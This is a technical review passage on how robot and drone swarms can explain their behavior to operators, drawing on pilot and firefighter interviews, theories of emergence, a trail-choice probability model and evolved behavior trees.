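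Pilots' accounts of real flights support this. The pilot who imagined the half-landed swarm said that in trials, the crew were more likely to land a drone manually if it did something odd, like suddenly turning around, and they were not sure why. With one drone, that ends one flight, but an operator who reacted the same way to a swarm could end a search that was going well.

*Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) collected more of these real events. Its nine participants flew medium and large drones, one at a time, for the Royal Air Force or for companies, and had an average of 527 hours' experience with them. Each described one occasion when the crew decided to intervene in automated flight and one when the system prompted them to. Of the nine interventions that crews chose themselves, three dealt with bad weather, three dealt with a failure the system had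 not yet reported, two corrected a data-entry mistake, and one avoided other aircraft.

One pilot said that the automatic speed or height hold can appear to do the opposite of what you asked, which makes you want to take control "until you realize what it's doing". Another, recalling an incident, would not have trusted the aircraft at the time because "I don't know what it's doing". A third distrusted the system only in the first moments of a failure, when no warning had appeared and the crew did not yet understand the problem. Grindley and colleagues counted the factors associated with distrust and found that the most common was not knowing enough about how the system works (17 mentions), followed by not knowing its current status (16).

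Human-factors researchers call this experience automation surprise. People who experience it ask what the system is doing, why it did that and what it will do next. Pilots in both studies asked all three questions, often together, and "what is it doing?" mattered at least as much as "why?". A good status message would probably have satisfied them in many cases.

There is little evidence about what operators would ask of a swarm in particular. In the Parnell study, two of the six pilots made nearly all the clear requests. When the researchers sorted the pilots' remarks about trust by topic, they counted 154 mentions for single drones and only 48 for swarms. These counts are not very reliable either, and the quotations are more useful. Two other human-factors professionals sorted a sample of the transcripts and at first agreed with the main researcher only about 40% of the time, rising to 72%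 and 65% after discussion. Parnell and colleagues also report kappas of 0.96 and 0.94, but those cannot come from the same comparison, since kappa is never higher than the raw agreement.

### Operators and the experts' six categories

Most of what prospective operators asked for fits in the six categories that Naiseh and colleagues drew from swarm experts, but the emphasis differs.

| Experts' category | What prospective operators wanted to know | Source |
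|---|---|---|
| Consensus | How uncertain the swarm is about an object | Clark and colleagues |
| Path planning | Where the drones are and what they will do next | Clark and colleagues, Parnell and colleagues |
| Communication | Whether the drones are still connected | Clark and colleagues |
| Scheduling | Which task the drones are doing | Clark and colleagues |
| Hardware | Battery level and structural condition; whether a reading is out of date | Clark and colleagues, Grindley and colleagues |
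| Architecture and design | What the system can do, and what it will do if something fails | Parnell and colleagues |

Consensus was the experts' favorite topic, but prospective operators hardly mentioned it. Clark and colleagues list the number of robots that agree on a classification as something for designers to consider, but only in the discussion section of their workshop article. The Swedish firefighters came close to the idea. In their scenario, a drone that spots a possible fire calls in others to verify it, and the rest of the swarm spreads out to fill the gaps. They treated this as something the swarm would handle itself, and the scenario doesn't describe the operator following the check.

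A swarm could record agreement between its drones, as the experts would like, but operators may need it reported as confidence in a sighting. If only two of the three drones that have looked at a shape classify it as a person, the swarm could report that disagreement as "probably a person, worth another look", which the analyst can act on.

Operators cared about communication among the robots when they could do something about it. In the merged mission, the operator watches the drones' connections and can move the drones closer together to improve them, or call back drones with low batteries before they drop out. The professionals also wanted drones that lose contact to follow a prearranged behavior, such as carrying out their last instruction and then patrolling the area until the connection returns. An operator who knows the arrangement can predict what the lost drones are doing without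 hearing from them, which makes this one of the few questions that can be answered in advance.

The firefighters whom Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues interviewed wanted robots to relay communications between them, because their radios work badly in many of the places they go. They also wanted robots to carry reassuring messages to trapped people.

Questions about the mission itself don't fit well into the six categories. Prospective operators wanted to know where the casualties were, which routes were blocked, how the fire was moving and where to send people next. The findings may conflict less than they appear to, because Naiseh and colleagues asked experts to debug a swarm that had failed, while the other researchers mostly asked people to describe a mission that was going well. A fair comparison would show both groups the same failure, which none of these studies did.

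The operators' silence about consensus is also limited evidence of what they want to know. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues interviewed eight people about storage, in places that included a supermarket, a food bank and a museum. They presented the swarm as a system that sorts whatever goes in and produces items on request. The interviewees had an information sheet about swarm robotics, but the researchers did not describe how the robots inside the system worked, so the interviewees had little basis for asking how the robots reach agreement. They asked for efficient storage and automatic stock checks.

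### Less information, better chosen

People in several studies worried about having too much to read. The firefighters already handle a lot of information at an incident, and they wanted robots to give them clear, relevant, digested information instead of raw data. One pilot in the Parnell study said much the same about swarms, and thought even a simple trend line would be quite important for seeing how the swarm had been performing. Another pilot wondered how he would deal with one stray drone and tell the right people about it while managing nine others.

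The Swedish search-and-rescue professionals had a concrete complaint, because they had just sat through the messages. The simulated system sent so many that participants found them overwhelming, although the messages did help to direct their attention. They wanted the software to pick out the important ones and put them all in one place. One participant asked for warnings to stay on the screen until the user dismisses them, perhaps in a scrolling list, so that someone who is busy can go back and read what they missed. (How well people perform with such displays is a separate matter, which experiments can measure.)

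The pilots of large drones complained instead that their displays often showed a current value without its history, so a slow decline was hard to notice until it crossed the warning threshold. Some readings were out of date but looked current. One pilot described asking, during a failure, which instruments were giving false readings. Others praised graphs that plot a value over time and indicators of how reliable the incoming data are.

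These complaints are compatible. The large-drone pilots wanted a few details that would let them judge the rest of the information: which way a value was moving, how old it was and how reliable it was. An explanation needs the same details. For example, "The eastern group has stopped because it lost contact" is much less useful to an operator if the last report from that group is four minutes old.

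The firefighters are used to bad information, such as a call about a burning hedge when a building is on fire, or a report that nobody is trapped when somebody is. But one warned that the first time a robot system failed, "you've lost the cause". A system that confidently gives a wrong explanation could quickly lose their trust.

Drones can also convey information through sound and light. Several large-drone pilots said that hearing an aircraft had helped them notice or solve a problem, but a pilot in a distant control station cannot hear it. The search-and-rescue professionals asked for sound alerts. Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024) built a drone system for emergencies that firefighters can interact with through sound and lights as well as a graphical interface. Ground crews whose hands are full may see no display except a light on the drone.

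Some of what pilots wanted to know should be taught before the flight. In the Parnell interviews, trust came mostly from experience with the aircraft, and one pilot argued that operators should have experienced unusual situations, either for real or in a simulator. A pilot who has seen the drones land to make way for an approaching aircraft during training will recognize the behavior in the field. Training uses no radio bandwidth and doesn't distract the operator during a mission, but it only covers situations the trainers thought of, and a swarm can produce others.

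### The same event for different people

A person's job determines which answer is useful. Longo (2026) separates three things that people often confuse when they ask for an understandable swarm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo's report for a Dutch project on swarms for soldiers and first responders, reviews the literature in philosophy, ethics and disaster studies and does not include a user study.

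*Transparency*, in Longo's sense, means that people have a workable understanding of which data the system uses and how its algorithms turn them into decisions. *Explainability* means giving people a reason for a particular action when they need it, and fitting that reason to their role. *Traceability* means being able to reconstruct what the system did from records that nobody can secretly alter.

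The drones that land for an approaching aircraft illustrate all three. The system is transparent if the operator knows in advance that the drones have this rule and roughly what triggers it. It provides an explanation if it reports that the six drones nearest the aircraft have landed and will take off again once it has passed. It is traceable if an investigator can establish a month later which drones detected the aircraft, at what distance, and in what order they landed. A swarm can have any one of these without the others. The operator might receive a clear message that the system never saves, or the drones might keep complete logs that nobody can read during the mission.

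Combining Longo's distinction with the interviews gives a rough picture of who needs what.

| Role | What the person has to decide | What helps most | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm operator | Whether to step in | What is wrong, which drones it affects and what they will do next | At once |
| Analyst | Which casualties come first | Positions, images and the uncertainty of each sighting | During the search |
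| Incident commander | Where to send people | The state of the fire or the casualties, and how it may develop | In regular updates |
| Developer | What to change in the swarm | The robots' exchanges, settings and design choices | Mostly afterward |
| Investigator | What happened and who could have prevented it | A complete record with times | Afterward |

The first three rows are based on what pilots, commanders and unmanned-vehicle professionals described, and the developer's row is based on the swarm experts' questions. The last row is the least certain because none of these studies set out to recruit accident investigators. It is based on what firefighters said about their own inquiries and on Longo's argument.

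Real teams don't fit the table neatly. In the Swedish fire departments, the pilot stands near the commander and talks to them. Bjurling and colleagues describe the operator and the swarm as a single unit from the commander's point of view. The operator has to relay any explanation meant for the commander, and so must understand it well enough to repeat it in a sentence.

Sorting information by role can also hide something important. Suppose the analyst sees that the swarm has found no casualties in the eastern half of a town, but only the operator sees that most of the eastern drones have landed. The analyst could easily conclude that the area is clear. Clark and colleagues raise the open question of whether the analyst should know how the swarm is performing and whether the operator should know which casualties the analyst is looking at. In this case, at least, the analyst needs to know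 that most of the eastern drones have stopped searching.

Longo gives "prioritised due to 85% thermal match and motion anomaly" as an example of the short reason a dashboard might show during a mission. An analyst could use that, but it explains a judgment about one casualty, and a single drone could have produced it. It would not help an operator who wants to know why half the drones landed, since that answer depends on where the drones were relative to one another and to the aircraft. Longo acknowledges that such displays may not reveal how the robots coordinate or what emerges from it.

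### Reconstructing what happened

The firefighters interviewed by Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues explicitly asked for the system to keep a timestamped record of the data that robots gather, because they would need it for internal investigations. They also wanted people to make the decisions. One said that their service would not accept the risk of robots fighting fires on their own, and imagined the headlines if the robots made a mistake while firefighters stood outside.

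Drone crews already work with records like this. One pilot in the Parnell study said that the flight controllers his team uses log a lot of data, and that the team can usually get a good idea of what went wrong by going through it. Another recalled a problem that his team eventually traced to the autopilot's manufacturer. Finding the cause restored the team's trust and shifted responsibility to the manufacturer. They felt more at ease because it meant that what they had been doing was right.

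That second effect matters more as the system becomes more complicated. Longo describes how everyone involved with an autonomous system can disclaim responsibility for it. The designers built only an early framework, the installers followed the protocol, the managers relied on expert advice, and the operator points out that the system acted on its own. In practice, people tend to blame the person nearest to the system, whom researchers call the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. For a swarm, that person is usually the operator, who may have had less influence over what happened than any of the others.

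A record can protect the operator if it contains the right information. Longo argues that it should preserve the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome. If the drones land to make way for an aircraft, the search stops and a casualty dies before it resumes, an investigator will want to know whether there really was an aircraft, which drones detected it, what the operator's screen showed, and whether the operator could have sent the drones back up. If the screen showed that the drones were recharging, the operator's decision to wait looks more reasonable.

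So the system would have to store its explanations along with the data behind them. Even a false explanation is good evidence of what the operator had reason to believe. The stored explanations would also help investigators distinguish, as Longo wants them to, between people who were overloaded or not competent for the task, people who broke a rule they should have kept, and people who reasonably disagreed about what the rule should be.

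The firefighters' request for times is harder to meet for a swarm than for a single drone. One stopped robot can hold back its neighbors, which then hold back theirs, so explaining the failure requires knowing the order of events. But each robot keeps time with its own clock. If two clocks differ by a few seconds, the record may show a neighbor stopping before the robot that failed, and an investigator could blame the wrong one.

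People in these studies asked for different kinds of logs. The search-and-rescue participant wanted a scrolling list of the warnings the system had sent. The mission drawn up from Clark and colleagues' workshop includes an audit trail that lets the analyst track the swarm's activities during the search. Neither log would necessarily include what the robots sensed or the messages they exchanged, which an investigator or developer would look for first.

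Disaster survivors might also have questions. A drone swarm that sorts casualties by urgency will pass some people over, and Longo argues that those people should be able to learn how it set its priorities and to contest them. None of these studies asked survivors what they would want to know.

Longo also warns of what legal scholars call a transparency fallacy, in which a system gives reasons to people who cannot check or correct anything. The Swedish search-and-rescue professionals experienced a mild version of this. Their simulated system clearly showed them that a drone's battery was low. One participant wanted to choose between sending the drone home and landing it immediately, but the options during the mission were an emergency landing or calling off the search, and a better explanation of the battery warning would not have changed that.

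## Can behavior that no robot planned be explained?

When six drones land to make way for an aircraft, each has detected the aircraft and followed a rule, so an operator can get a clear answer about any one drone. The behavior of a whole swarm can be harder to explain. If it came from local rules, no robot aimed at the result or compared it with alternatives, so the swarm had no reason for it in the way a person or committee would. The robots that gathered into a cluster in Gauci and colleagues' experiments, for example, had no memory in which to store such a goal.

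Behavior that no robot planned can still be explained. People ask why a river flooded without expecting the river to have had a reason. But there are several kinds of explanation, and only some of them work for a swarm.

### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

Whether the robots' rules can explain the group's behavior depends on how the two are related. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau distinguishes three ways a property of a whole can emerge from its parts.

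- *Nominal emergence*: the whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have. A cup of water is transparent, but a single molecule isn't. A swarm can be spread out, but a single robot can't.
- *Weak emergence*: the property also follows from the parts and their interactions, but only by a simulation that works through those interactions step by step.
- *Strong emergence*: the property depends on the parts but has causal powers that nothing about the parts accounts for.

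Nominal emergence is a category so broad that it includes even the roundness of a circle, since a single point has no shape. But anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a center can immediately work out that they form a circle. Bedau calls such a property "resultant", and it is not difficult to explain.

If a swarm were strongly emergent, it would have powers that no facts about its robots could account for, so explanation would fail at some point. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, called the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and noted that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, then about 25 years old. Nothing in the swarm experiments suggests that robot swarms are strongly emergent.

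That leaves weak emergence, which Bedau defines strictly. A state of the whole is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the rule that governs the parts plus the external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions include the starting arrangement, anything that enters or leaves the system, and every chance event, so the derivation takes chance events as given and does not explain them.

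Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, expands and throws off debris before settling down after 1,103 steps, and the only way to find this out is to run it. If the rule is changed so that living cells never die and a dead cell comes alive when it has at least one living neighbor, a single living cell becomes a square that is $2t+1$ cells wide after $t$ steps. Its width at any step can be calculated without running the steps before it, so this growth is not weakly emergent.

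The gathering robots provide examples of both. With one moving robot and one that stands still, each loop reduces the squared distance between them by the same amount, $4Rr$. The distance after $m$ loops is therefore

$$d_m = \sqrt{d_0^2 - 4Rrm}$$

which gives the answer in one step and makes this a resultant property. For 40 robots nobody has such a formula. Bedau would say that their gathering is weakly emergent only if no short cut exists, whether or not anyone has looked for one, and that a faster computer would make no difference. Engineers can rarely prove that no short cut exists. When they call a swarm's behavior weakly emergent, they usually mean that in practice they have to run the swarm or watch it.

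Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that this definition is too broad, and that a weakly emergent state should also be compressible, meaning that a short description can capture it. Deriving the exact positions of 40 robots after an hour of random driving might take a simulation, but the positions form no pattern. "All in one cluster" is a short description, and operators tend to ask about patterns like that.

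On any of these versions, weakly emergent behavior has an explanation in terms of the robots. But that explanation may be too long for anyone to follow, and may leave out what the operator wanted to know.

### One rule and two routes

Suppose robots travel from a base to a work site, and two equally good routes connect them. A virtual trail on each route records how many robots have used it, and each robot that reaches the fork chooses on that basis. The biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues proposed a suitable rule in 1990 for ants, which leave a chemical called pheromone where they walk. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of past passages, the next robot takes route A with probability

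$$P(A) = \frac{(k+A)^n}{(k+A)^n + (k+B)^n}$$

The constant $k$ is the attraction of an unmarked route, so a large $k$ makes the first few passages count for little. The exponent $n$ sets how strongly the robots respond to a difference between the trails. Le Goff and Soulier (2017), in *Parameter Estimation of a Two-Colored Urn Model Class*, give the values that Deneubourg's team proposed, $k = 20$ and $n = 2$, which produce these probabilities:

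| Past passages on A and B | A's share of traffic so far | Probability that the next robot takes A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | none yet | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 100 and 20 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

At 10 to 5, the next robot takes A less often than A's share of the traffic so far, so the share tends to fall back toward half. At 100 to 20, the next robot takes A more often than that, so the share tends to rise. A little algebra locates the turning point. When $n = 2$, the leading route's share grows on average if

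$$AB > k^2$$

With $k = 20$, this happens once the product of the two counts passes 400, for example at 25 to 17. Roughly the first 40 robots therefore choose with nearly even odds, and after that a lead tends to reinforce itself.

Le Goff and Soulier also describe the long-run outcomes. If $n$ is greater than 1, every robot takes the same route from some point on. If $n$ is less than 1, the traffic ends up evenly split. If $n$ is exactly 1, the split settles at a random value, and with $k = 20$ about two runs in three would end with A's share between 42% and 58%.

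The rule with $n = 2$ explains why one route wins, but not why that route is A, because swapping the names of the routes leaves the rule unchanged. Before the first robot sets out, each route has a 50% chance of winning. A contrastive explanation of "why A rather than B?" has to point to a difference between the two, and the only difference here is which route the early robots happened to take.

Those early choices strongly affect which route wins, and a simple model shows how much. Each route has a clock that goes off after a random (exponential) waiting time, which averages $1/(k+A)^2$ for route A and $1/(k+B)^2$ for route B. Whichever clock goes off first sends the next robot down its route, and that route's average wait then gets shorter. This reproduces the rule's probabilities exactly. Route A wins if all its remaining waits add up to less than all of B's. When A leads 10 to 5, it wins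 about 88% of the time. Even after a single robot has passed, the route it took has about a 61% chance of winning, although that robot's choice was a coin toss, so another run could just as easily end at B.

If the routes differ, "why A?" may have a better answer. *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* describes robots that came to a fork with no trail to guide them. One branch turned 30 degrees away from their path and the other 120 degrees. The robots took the straighter branch in 107 of 145 cases (74%), and real ants did so in 66%. With a bias this large from the start, the shape of the fork would explain most of the outcome.

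### Following the mechanism

One way to explain the result is to describe the mechanism, meaning what each robot does and how the robots' actions add up. Each robot that takes a route strengthens the trail on it, which makes the next robot more likely to go the same way, so the difference between the trails grows. This explains how the swarm ended up on one route and most of why one route wins at all.

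Saying that robots take A because the swarm favors it can sound circular, since the swarm favors A because robots take it. Philosophers have the same worry about "downward causation", in which a whole affects its own parts. Bedau replies that the cause and the effect come at different times. A traffic jam slows the next car to arrive, even though the jam is nothing more than the cars already in it. Likewise, the first hundred passages influence the next robot.

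Some engineers build the connection between the group and the robot into the controller. Jin and colleagues treat a swarm as a density $\rho$, the number of robots per unit of area, which changes over time for three reasons:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(u\rho) + \nabla\cdot(D\nabla\rho) + R$$

The first term carries robots along with velocity $u$, toward a target for example. The second spreads them out from crowded places, at a rate set by $D$. The third, $R$, moves robots from one phase of the task to another, such as from exploring to heading home. For a single robot, the first two terms become a velocity:

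$$v = u - \frac{D}{\rho}\nabla\rho$$

Targets and other cues pull the robot toward them, while a correction steers it away from crowding. If an operator asked why the swarm had thinned out near a doorway, an engineer could check whether the robots were spreading out from a crowd or being pulled toward something else. Jin and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on small wheeled robots, with tasks that included search and rescue. A neural network sets the strength of each term from what the robot senses, and the equations don't explain why it sets those strengths. The match between the two levels is also exact only for a continuous density, which a few dozen robots can only approximate.

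A bigger problem for explanation by mechanism is that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, as research on real ants has shown. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, filmed groups of 1,000 ants exploring an empty arena one meter across. They estimated the pheromone at each spot from the number of ants that had already walked over it. The ants turned in proportion to

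$$\frac{L-R}{L+R}$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the amounts of pheromone ahead on the left and on the right. This is a proportional response, more like $n = 1$ than $n = 2$, so it seemed to conflict with the earlier experiments in which ants settled on one branch of a bridge. But when Perna and colleagues simulated ants with this response on a bridge with two branches, about 70% of them ended up using the same branch.

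The explanation is that ants' movement is noisy. An ant does not walk exactly in the direction it is aiming for, so the branch it takes at the fork is partly random. The probability that it goes left follows an S-shaped curve, much like the one Deneubourg's rule gives with $n = 2$. The rule can therefore fit the traffic on the bridge while being wrong about what an individual ant does.

Le Goff and Soulier tested the rule itself by sending ants through a fork one at a time, in 50 trials of 100 passages each. The ants seemed to settle on one branch in fewer than ten of the trials. The best estimate of $n$ was 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.99, so they could not tell whether ants would always settle on one branch eventually. They also proved that a single run, however long, is not enough to determine both $k$ and $n$. When $n$ is above 1, this is because every ant eventually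 takes the same branch, and further passages then reveal nothing new.

Engineers have an advantage over biologists because they can look up the rule in the robots' program. But an investigator who has only the tracks from one mission is in much the same position as someone watching ants. The program is also only part of the mechanism, since wheel slip contributed to the result in the gathering experiments, as wobbly walking does in ants.

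### Running it again

Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, argued that nobody has explained a social pattern until they have produced it in a simulation of individuals who follow local rules. He did not claim that producing a pattern this way is always enough to explain it.

His standard suits weak emergence, where no shorter derivation exists. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) calls such explanations incompressible and describes following them as "crawling the causal web". Bedau argues that the complexity is in the web of causes itself, so people are not imagining it or merely failing to think hard enough.

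Simulation is most useful for what-if questions, such as what would happen if early passages counted for more. With $k = 1$, once the first robot has taken A, the second follows it with a probability of 80% instead of 52%. Two robots don't require a simulation, but for 200 robots that also have to avoid one another, simulating the changed swarm many times may be the only way to find out how it would behave.

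Replaying a single run explains much less. Bedau writes that such derivations are "awash with accidental information" and can hide a simpler account that would hold for many runs. For example, a list of 120 route choices that ends with route A ahead 100 to 20 is a complete derivation of the score, but an operator who read it all would learn little about why robots settle on one route.

Bedau uses gliders to show what the replay leaves out. A glider is a group of five living cells that travels diagonally across the Game of Life. A messy configuration might happen to send out six evenly spaced gliders, and the only explanation would be what each cell did in turn. A different configuration, called a glider gun, sends out the same six gliders, but its type also helps explain them, because any glider gun of this type would have sent them out, however its individual cells were arranged.

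Traffic jams work the same way. If a transit strike puts too many cars on the road, everyone will be late. The history of each car would account for the delay, but it would not show that different cars would have caused the same jam. Bedau concludes that explanations at the level of the group can be true and informative in their own right, even though the group consists only of its parts.

One route winning is like the traffic jam, because it would have happened even with the robots in a different order or with some of them missing. That the winner was A is more like the accidental gliders. An operator can't tell these two cases apart from a single run, but can by repeating the run in a simulator. If A wins about half the time, its victory was luck. If A wins 19 times out of 20, the routes must differ in some way that favors A, and that difference is worth finding.

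All this assumes that the simulator is accurate. The rule that Perna and colleagues measured produced trails in their simulation, but these were more winding than real trails and formed more loops. They concluded from these differences that the ants' response to pheromone does not fully explain the trails, and suggested that the ants may also keep track of their own direction. Even if the simulated trails had matched the real ones perfectly, another rule might have produced them too.

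### Giving the swarm a goal

Most people would say, more simply, that the swarm took route A because it wanted to get to the site quickly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat something as if it had beliefs and desires whenever doing so reliably predicts its behavior. He called this the intentional stance. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can better predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it.

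Describing a swarm as a single agent with a goal is attractive to an operator, who can't think through 40 controllers during a rescue. "The swarm is searching the eastern side for survivors" is short and usually lets the operator predict where the drones will go next. The professionals in Clark and colleagues' workshop wanted the swarm to report what it intended to do.

The two-route swarm shows where this can go wrong. "The swarm prefers A" is a fair summary at 100 to 20, since nine out of ten robots will go that way. "The swarm prefers A because it wants the shorter route" would be a different claim. Suppose route B stays closed until 100 robots have taken A, and then opens and turns out to be half as long. A swarm that wanted the shorter route would switch. According to the rule, the first robot to arrive after B opens takes it with a probability of

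$$\frac{20^2}{120^2 + 20^2} \approx 0.027$$

or less than 3%. Length appears nowhere in the rule. An operator who believed in the goal would expect the swarm to adapt and might wait a long time for it to happen.

A goal can summarize a swarm's behavior well in familiar conditions but predict poorly what it will do when conditions change. The description can be tested by changing something that should matter to a swarm with that goal. If the swarm responds as a swarm with that goal would, the description is useful, even if no robot has anything like a desire.

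The question "what was it for?" can also have a literal answer. An engineer might set $n$ to 2 so that all the robots settle on one route and leave the other clear for ground vehicles. That purpose is the engineer's, and it explains why one route won but not why A did. Other patterns serve nobody's purpose. Robots that get stuck in back-to-back pairs are following a rule that engineers chose to make them gather. If an operator asks why the swarm is "trying" to stay in pairs, the right answer is that it isn't, and that its designers didn't want it to.

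### What the observer decides

Before anyone can explain a behavior, someone has to say what the behavior is. Vega and Nowzari divide this into steps:

1. The observer starts with the robots' *trajectories*, their positions over time.
2. From these, the observer calculates *information*, such as speeds and distances.
3. For each behavior of interest, the observer picks out a few *information markers*, which are numbers that summarize the group.
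4. If the markers fall within a chosen range, the observer gives the group behavior its *name*.

They work through these steps with their six circling dots, treated as evenly spaced robots that move at a speed of 1 around a circle of radius 1. The name in question is "milling", which has two markers. One is the average speed, which must be above zero. The other is "circliness", which compares the robots farthest from and nearest to the group's center:

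$$\text{circliness} = \frac{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}{d_{\min}}$$

All six robots are the same distance from the center, so circliness is 0 and the group is milling. (The article's formula for the starting positions puts the robots 30 degrees apart, which would fill only half the circle. Even spacing requires 60.)

The same six robots also qualify as "diffusing", because Vega and Nowzari define that behavior by how evenly the robots are spaced. They don't qualify as "aggregating", because the area they enclose is much larger than the robots themselves. An operator could therefore correctly describe the same motion as milling or diffusing, and ask why the swarm is doing either. The answers might well differ, since one rule could keep the robots moving in a circle while another kept them apart.

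The observer's choices also affect when a behavior is counted as starting. In one of Vega and Nowzari's simulations, robots that started at random positions took about 100 seconds to get their circliness below the threshold for milling. A looser threshold would have put the start earlier. With the two routes, a natural marker of a decision is A's share of the traffic. At 100 to 20 the share is 83%, so a display with an 80% threshold would show that the swarm had chosen A, but one with a 90% threshold would show it as undecided. The answer to "why did it take so long to decide?" therefore depends partly on the display's threshold.

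Since a merry-go-round could produce the same circling, Vega and Nowzari propose that for any emergent behavior, a different hidden set-up would produce the same behavior through the next simpler kind of emergence. They therefore conclude that the classification of emergence depends entirely on what the observer perceives and knows.

Vega and Nowzari borrow the terms "nominal", "weak" and "strong" emergence from Bedau but define them differently. They call emergence nominal if the robots move independently of one another, weak if they don't, and strong if the system itself changes as it runs, with objects appearing and disappearing. The two-route swarm is weakly emergent by their definition, because each choice depends on earlier ones, but one route's eventual win is not weakly emergent by Bedau's, because a mathematical theorem provides a short cut to deriving it. Both definitions are reasonable,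 but an article that calls a swarm "weakly emergent" may not mean that its behavior is hard to derive.

Vega and Nowzari also disagree with Bedau about the role of the observer. For Bedau, whether something is weakly emergent doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Vega and Nowzari's own definitions support him, because they sort systems by whether the parts really influence one another. An observer who mistakes a merry-go-round for a swarm has misclassified it, but the mistake doesn't change how the merry-go-round works. The observer does choose which markers to use and where to set the thresholds. An explanation should state those choices, because otherwise two people could argue about why the swarm changed its behavior when they only disagree about whether it did.

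### Which questions have an answer

Whether an operator's question has an answer in principle depends on what kind of question it is.

| Question | Answer for the two routes | Does an answer exist? |
|---|---|---|
| How did this happen? | Each passage made the same route more attractive to the next robot | Yes, in the controllers, the robots' physics and the surroundings |
| What if something were different? | With $n = 1$, both routes would have stayed in use | Yes, though it may be a range of outcomes with probabilities |
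| Why this kind of pattern? | With $n$ above 1, one route always wins in the end | Yes, if the pattern would survive changes in the details |
| Why this instance of it? | The early robots happened to take A | Yes, but it may be only a history |
| For what purpose? | The engineer wanted to keep one route clear | Only if a person chose the rule or gave the order for that purpose |

An answer can exist without anyone being able to give it. The trails in the example store only the totals, 100 and 20. If nobody recorded the order in which the robots chose, the history of A's victory is lost, although there was one. This also applies to the experts' questions about consensus, since a swarm that records only its final level of agreement can't show how it got there. (How software can compute answers from the robots' rules and records is a separate problem.)

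A history may also end in a cause that explains nothing further. If an investigator asks why the first robot took A, the answer might be that its random number generator produced 0.31 and not 0.74. That number caused the choice but was not a reason for it, and knowing it would not help anyone predict the next mission.

An operator who asks why a swarm chose route A may want to know whether something is wrong with route B. If the routes are equally good and early traffic happened to favor A, it is useful to tell the operator this, because they then know that B is available if A becomes blocked. Answering that the swarm judged A to be better would be false and could discourage the operator from using B.

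The history also indicates how hard it would be to change the outcome. An operator could equalize a score of 10 to 5 by sending five robots along B, but at 100 to 20 it would take 80.

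## How can an explanation be computed from the robots' rules and records?

Software can answer an operator's question in two main ways. Engineers can give the robots a controller with readable rules and take the answer directly from those rules. They can also use a controller that people can't read, such as a neural network, and work out afterward what its actions depended on, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Most methods of both kinds start from a single robot, so they also need a way to extend the explanation to the group.

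### Controllers that people can read

A behavior tree is a program laid out as a branching diagram. At regular intervals (ten times a second in the example below), a signal called a tick enters at the top and passes down the branches. At the ends are leaves, which either check something or make the robot do something. Each branch immediately reports success, failure or "still running" to the node above it. Two kinds of node direct the tick:

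- A *sequence* ticks its branches from left to right and stops at the first one that doesn't succeed, like "check this, then do that".
- A *selection* ticks its branches from left to right and stops at the first one that doesn't fail, like "try this, or else that".

Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019), in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, had nine small robots evolve their own behavior trees for pushing a blue frisbee toward one end of a two-meter-long arena. Each robot's onboard computer kept a population of 256 trees, tested them in a simulation of the whole swarm, and bred new trees from the best ones. The robots also shared their best trees with each other. Every two minutes, each robot loaded its best tree and ran it. Over 20 runs of 16 minutes, the robots carried out 3.9 million simulations.

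Evolved trees can contain many useless nodes. The tree that Jones and colleagues chose to analyze had 134 nodes, most of which did nothing. For example, steps in a sequence never run if an earlier step always fails. A program removed the useless branches and left nine nodes. To check reductions of this kind, the researchers simulated nine robots with the original tree and with the short one, and required the two logs to match exactly.

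With the collision avoidance that the engineers had put in front of it, the short tree amounts to a selection with three branches:

- *Avoid*: if the infrared sensors detect an obstacle, turn away from it. (The frisbee is too low for these sensors.)
- *Push*: if the frisbee is straight ahead, steer by the compass. A robot that faces the goal end drives forward, and a robot that faces the other end stops.
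- *Search*: drive in a counterclockwise curve, and bend toward the frisbee if it is anywhere in view.

An operator might ask why a robot is standing still with the frisbee right in front of it. The tick passes *avoid*, because there is no obstacle, and reaches *push*. The camera check succeeds, but the compass shows that the robot faces the wrong end, so it stops. This answer is true and complete for this robot, but the tree contains only the camera check and the compass reading, not the reason for the rule. Trees with this rule did well in evolution because a push from there would send the frisbee the wrong way.

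The tree is much less useful for explaining how the group behaves. A single robot pushes the frisbee erratically and often drives it in a circle, but two robots side by side push it steadily toward the goal. When the frisbee drifts to one side, one of the robots spends more time in *search* and less in *push*, which turns the frisbee and both robots back. *Avoid* keeps the robots apart. Jones and colleagues discovered this by simulating one robot and then two, and someone reading only the tree's nine nodes would be unlikely to work it out. In further simulations, they found that performance rose faster than the number of robots, up to a swarm of seven, and took this as evidence of emergent cooperation.

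Reading the tree was still useful, because it let Jones and colleagues adjust four numbers in it by hand so that a single robot would push better. In simulation, one robot's score rose from 0.039 to 0.12 and the swarm's rose from 0.27 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the frisbee moves at a robot's top speed. The real swarm did less well, averaging 0.085 in the last two minutes of each run, compared with 0.21 in the robots' own simulations. Only seven of the nine robots in the chosen run had this tree, so anyone explaining the real swarm would have had to read another one as well.

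*A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) describes a swarm of twenty wheeled robots whose designers also chose behavior trees because a human observer can understand them. The designers, Jones and colleagues, suggest that an operator could query and modify the trees, but only the researchers read them in the experiment.

### Rules recovered from motion

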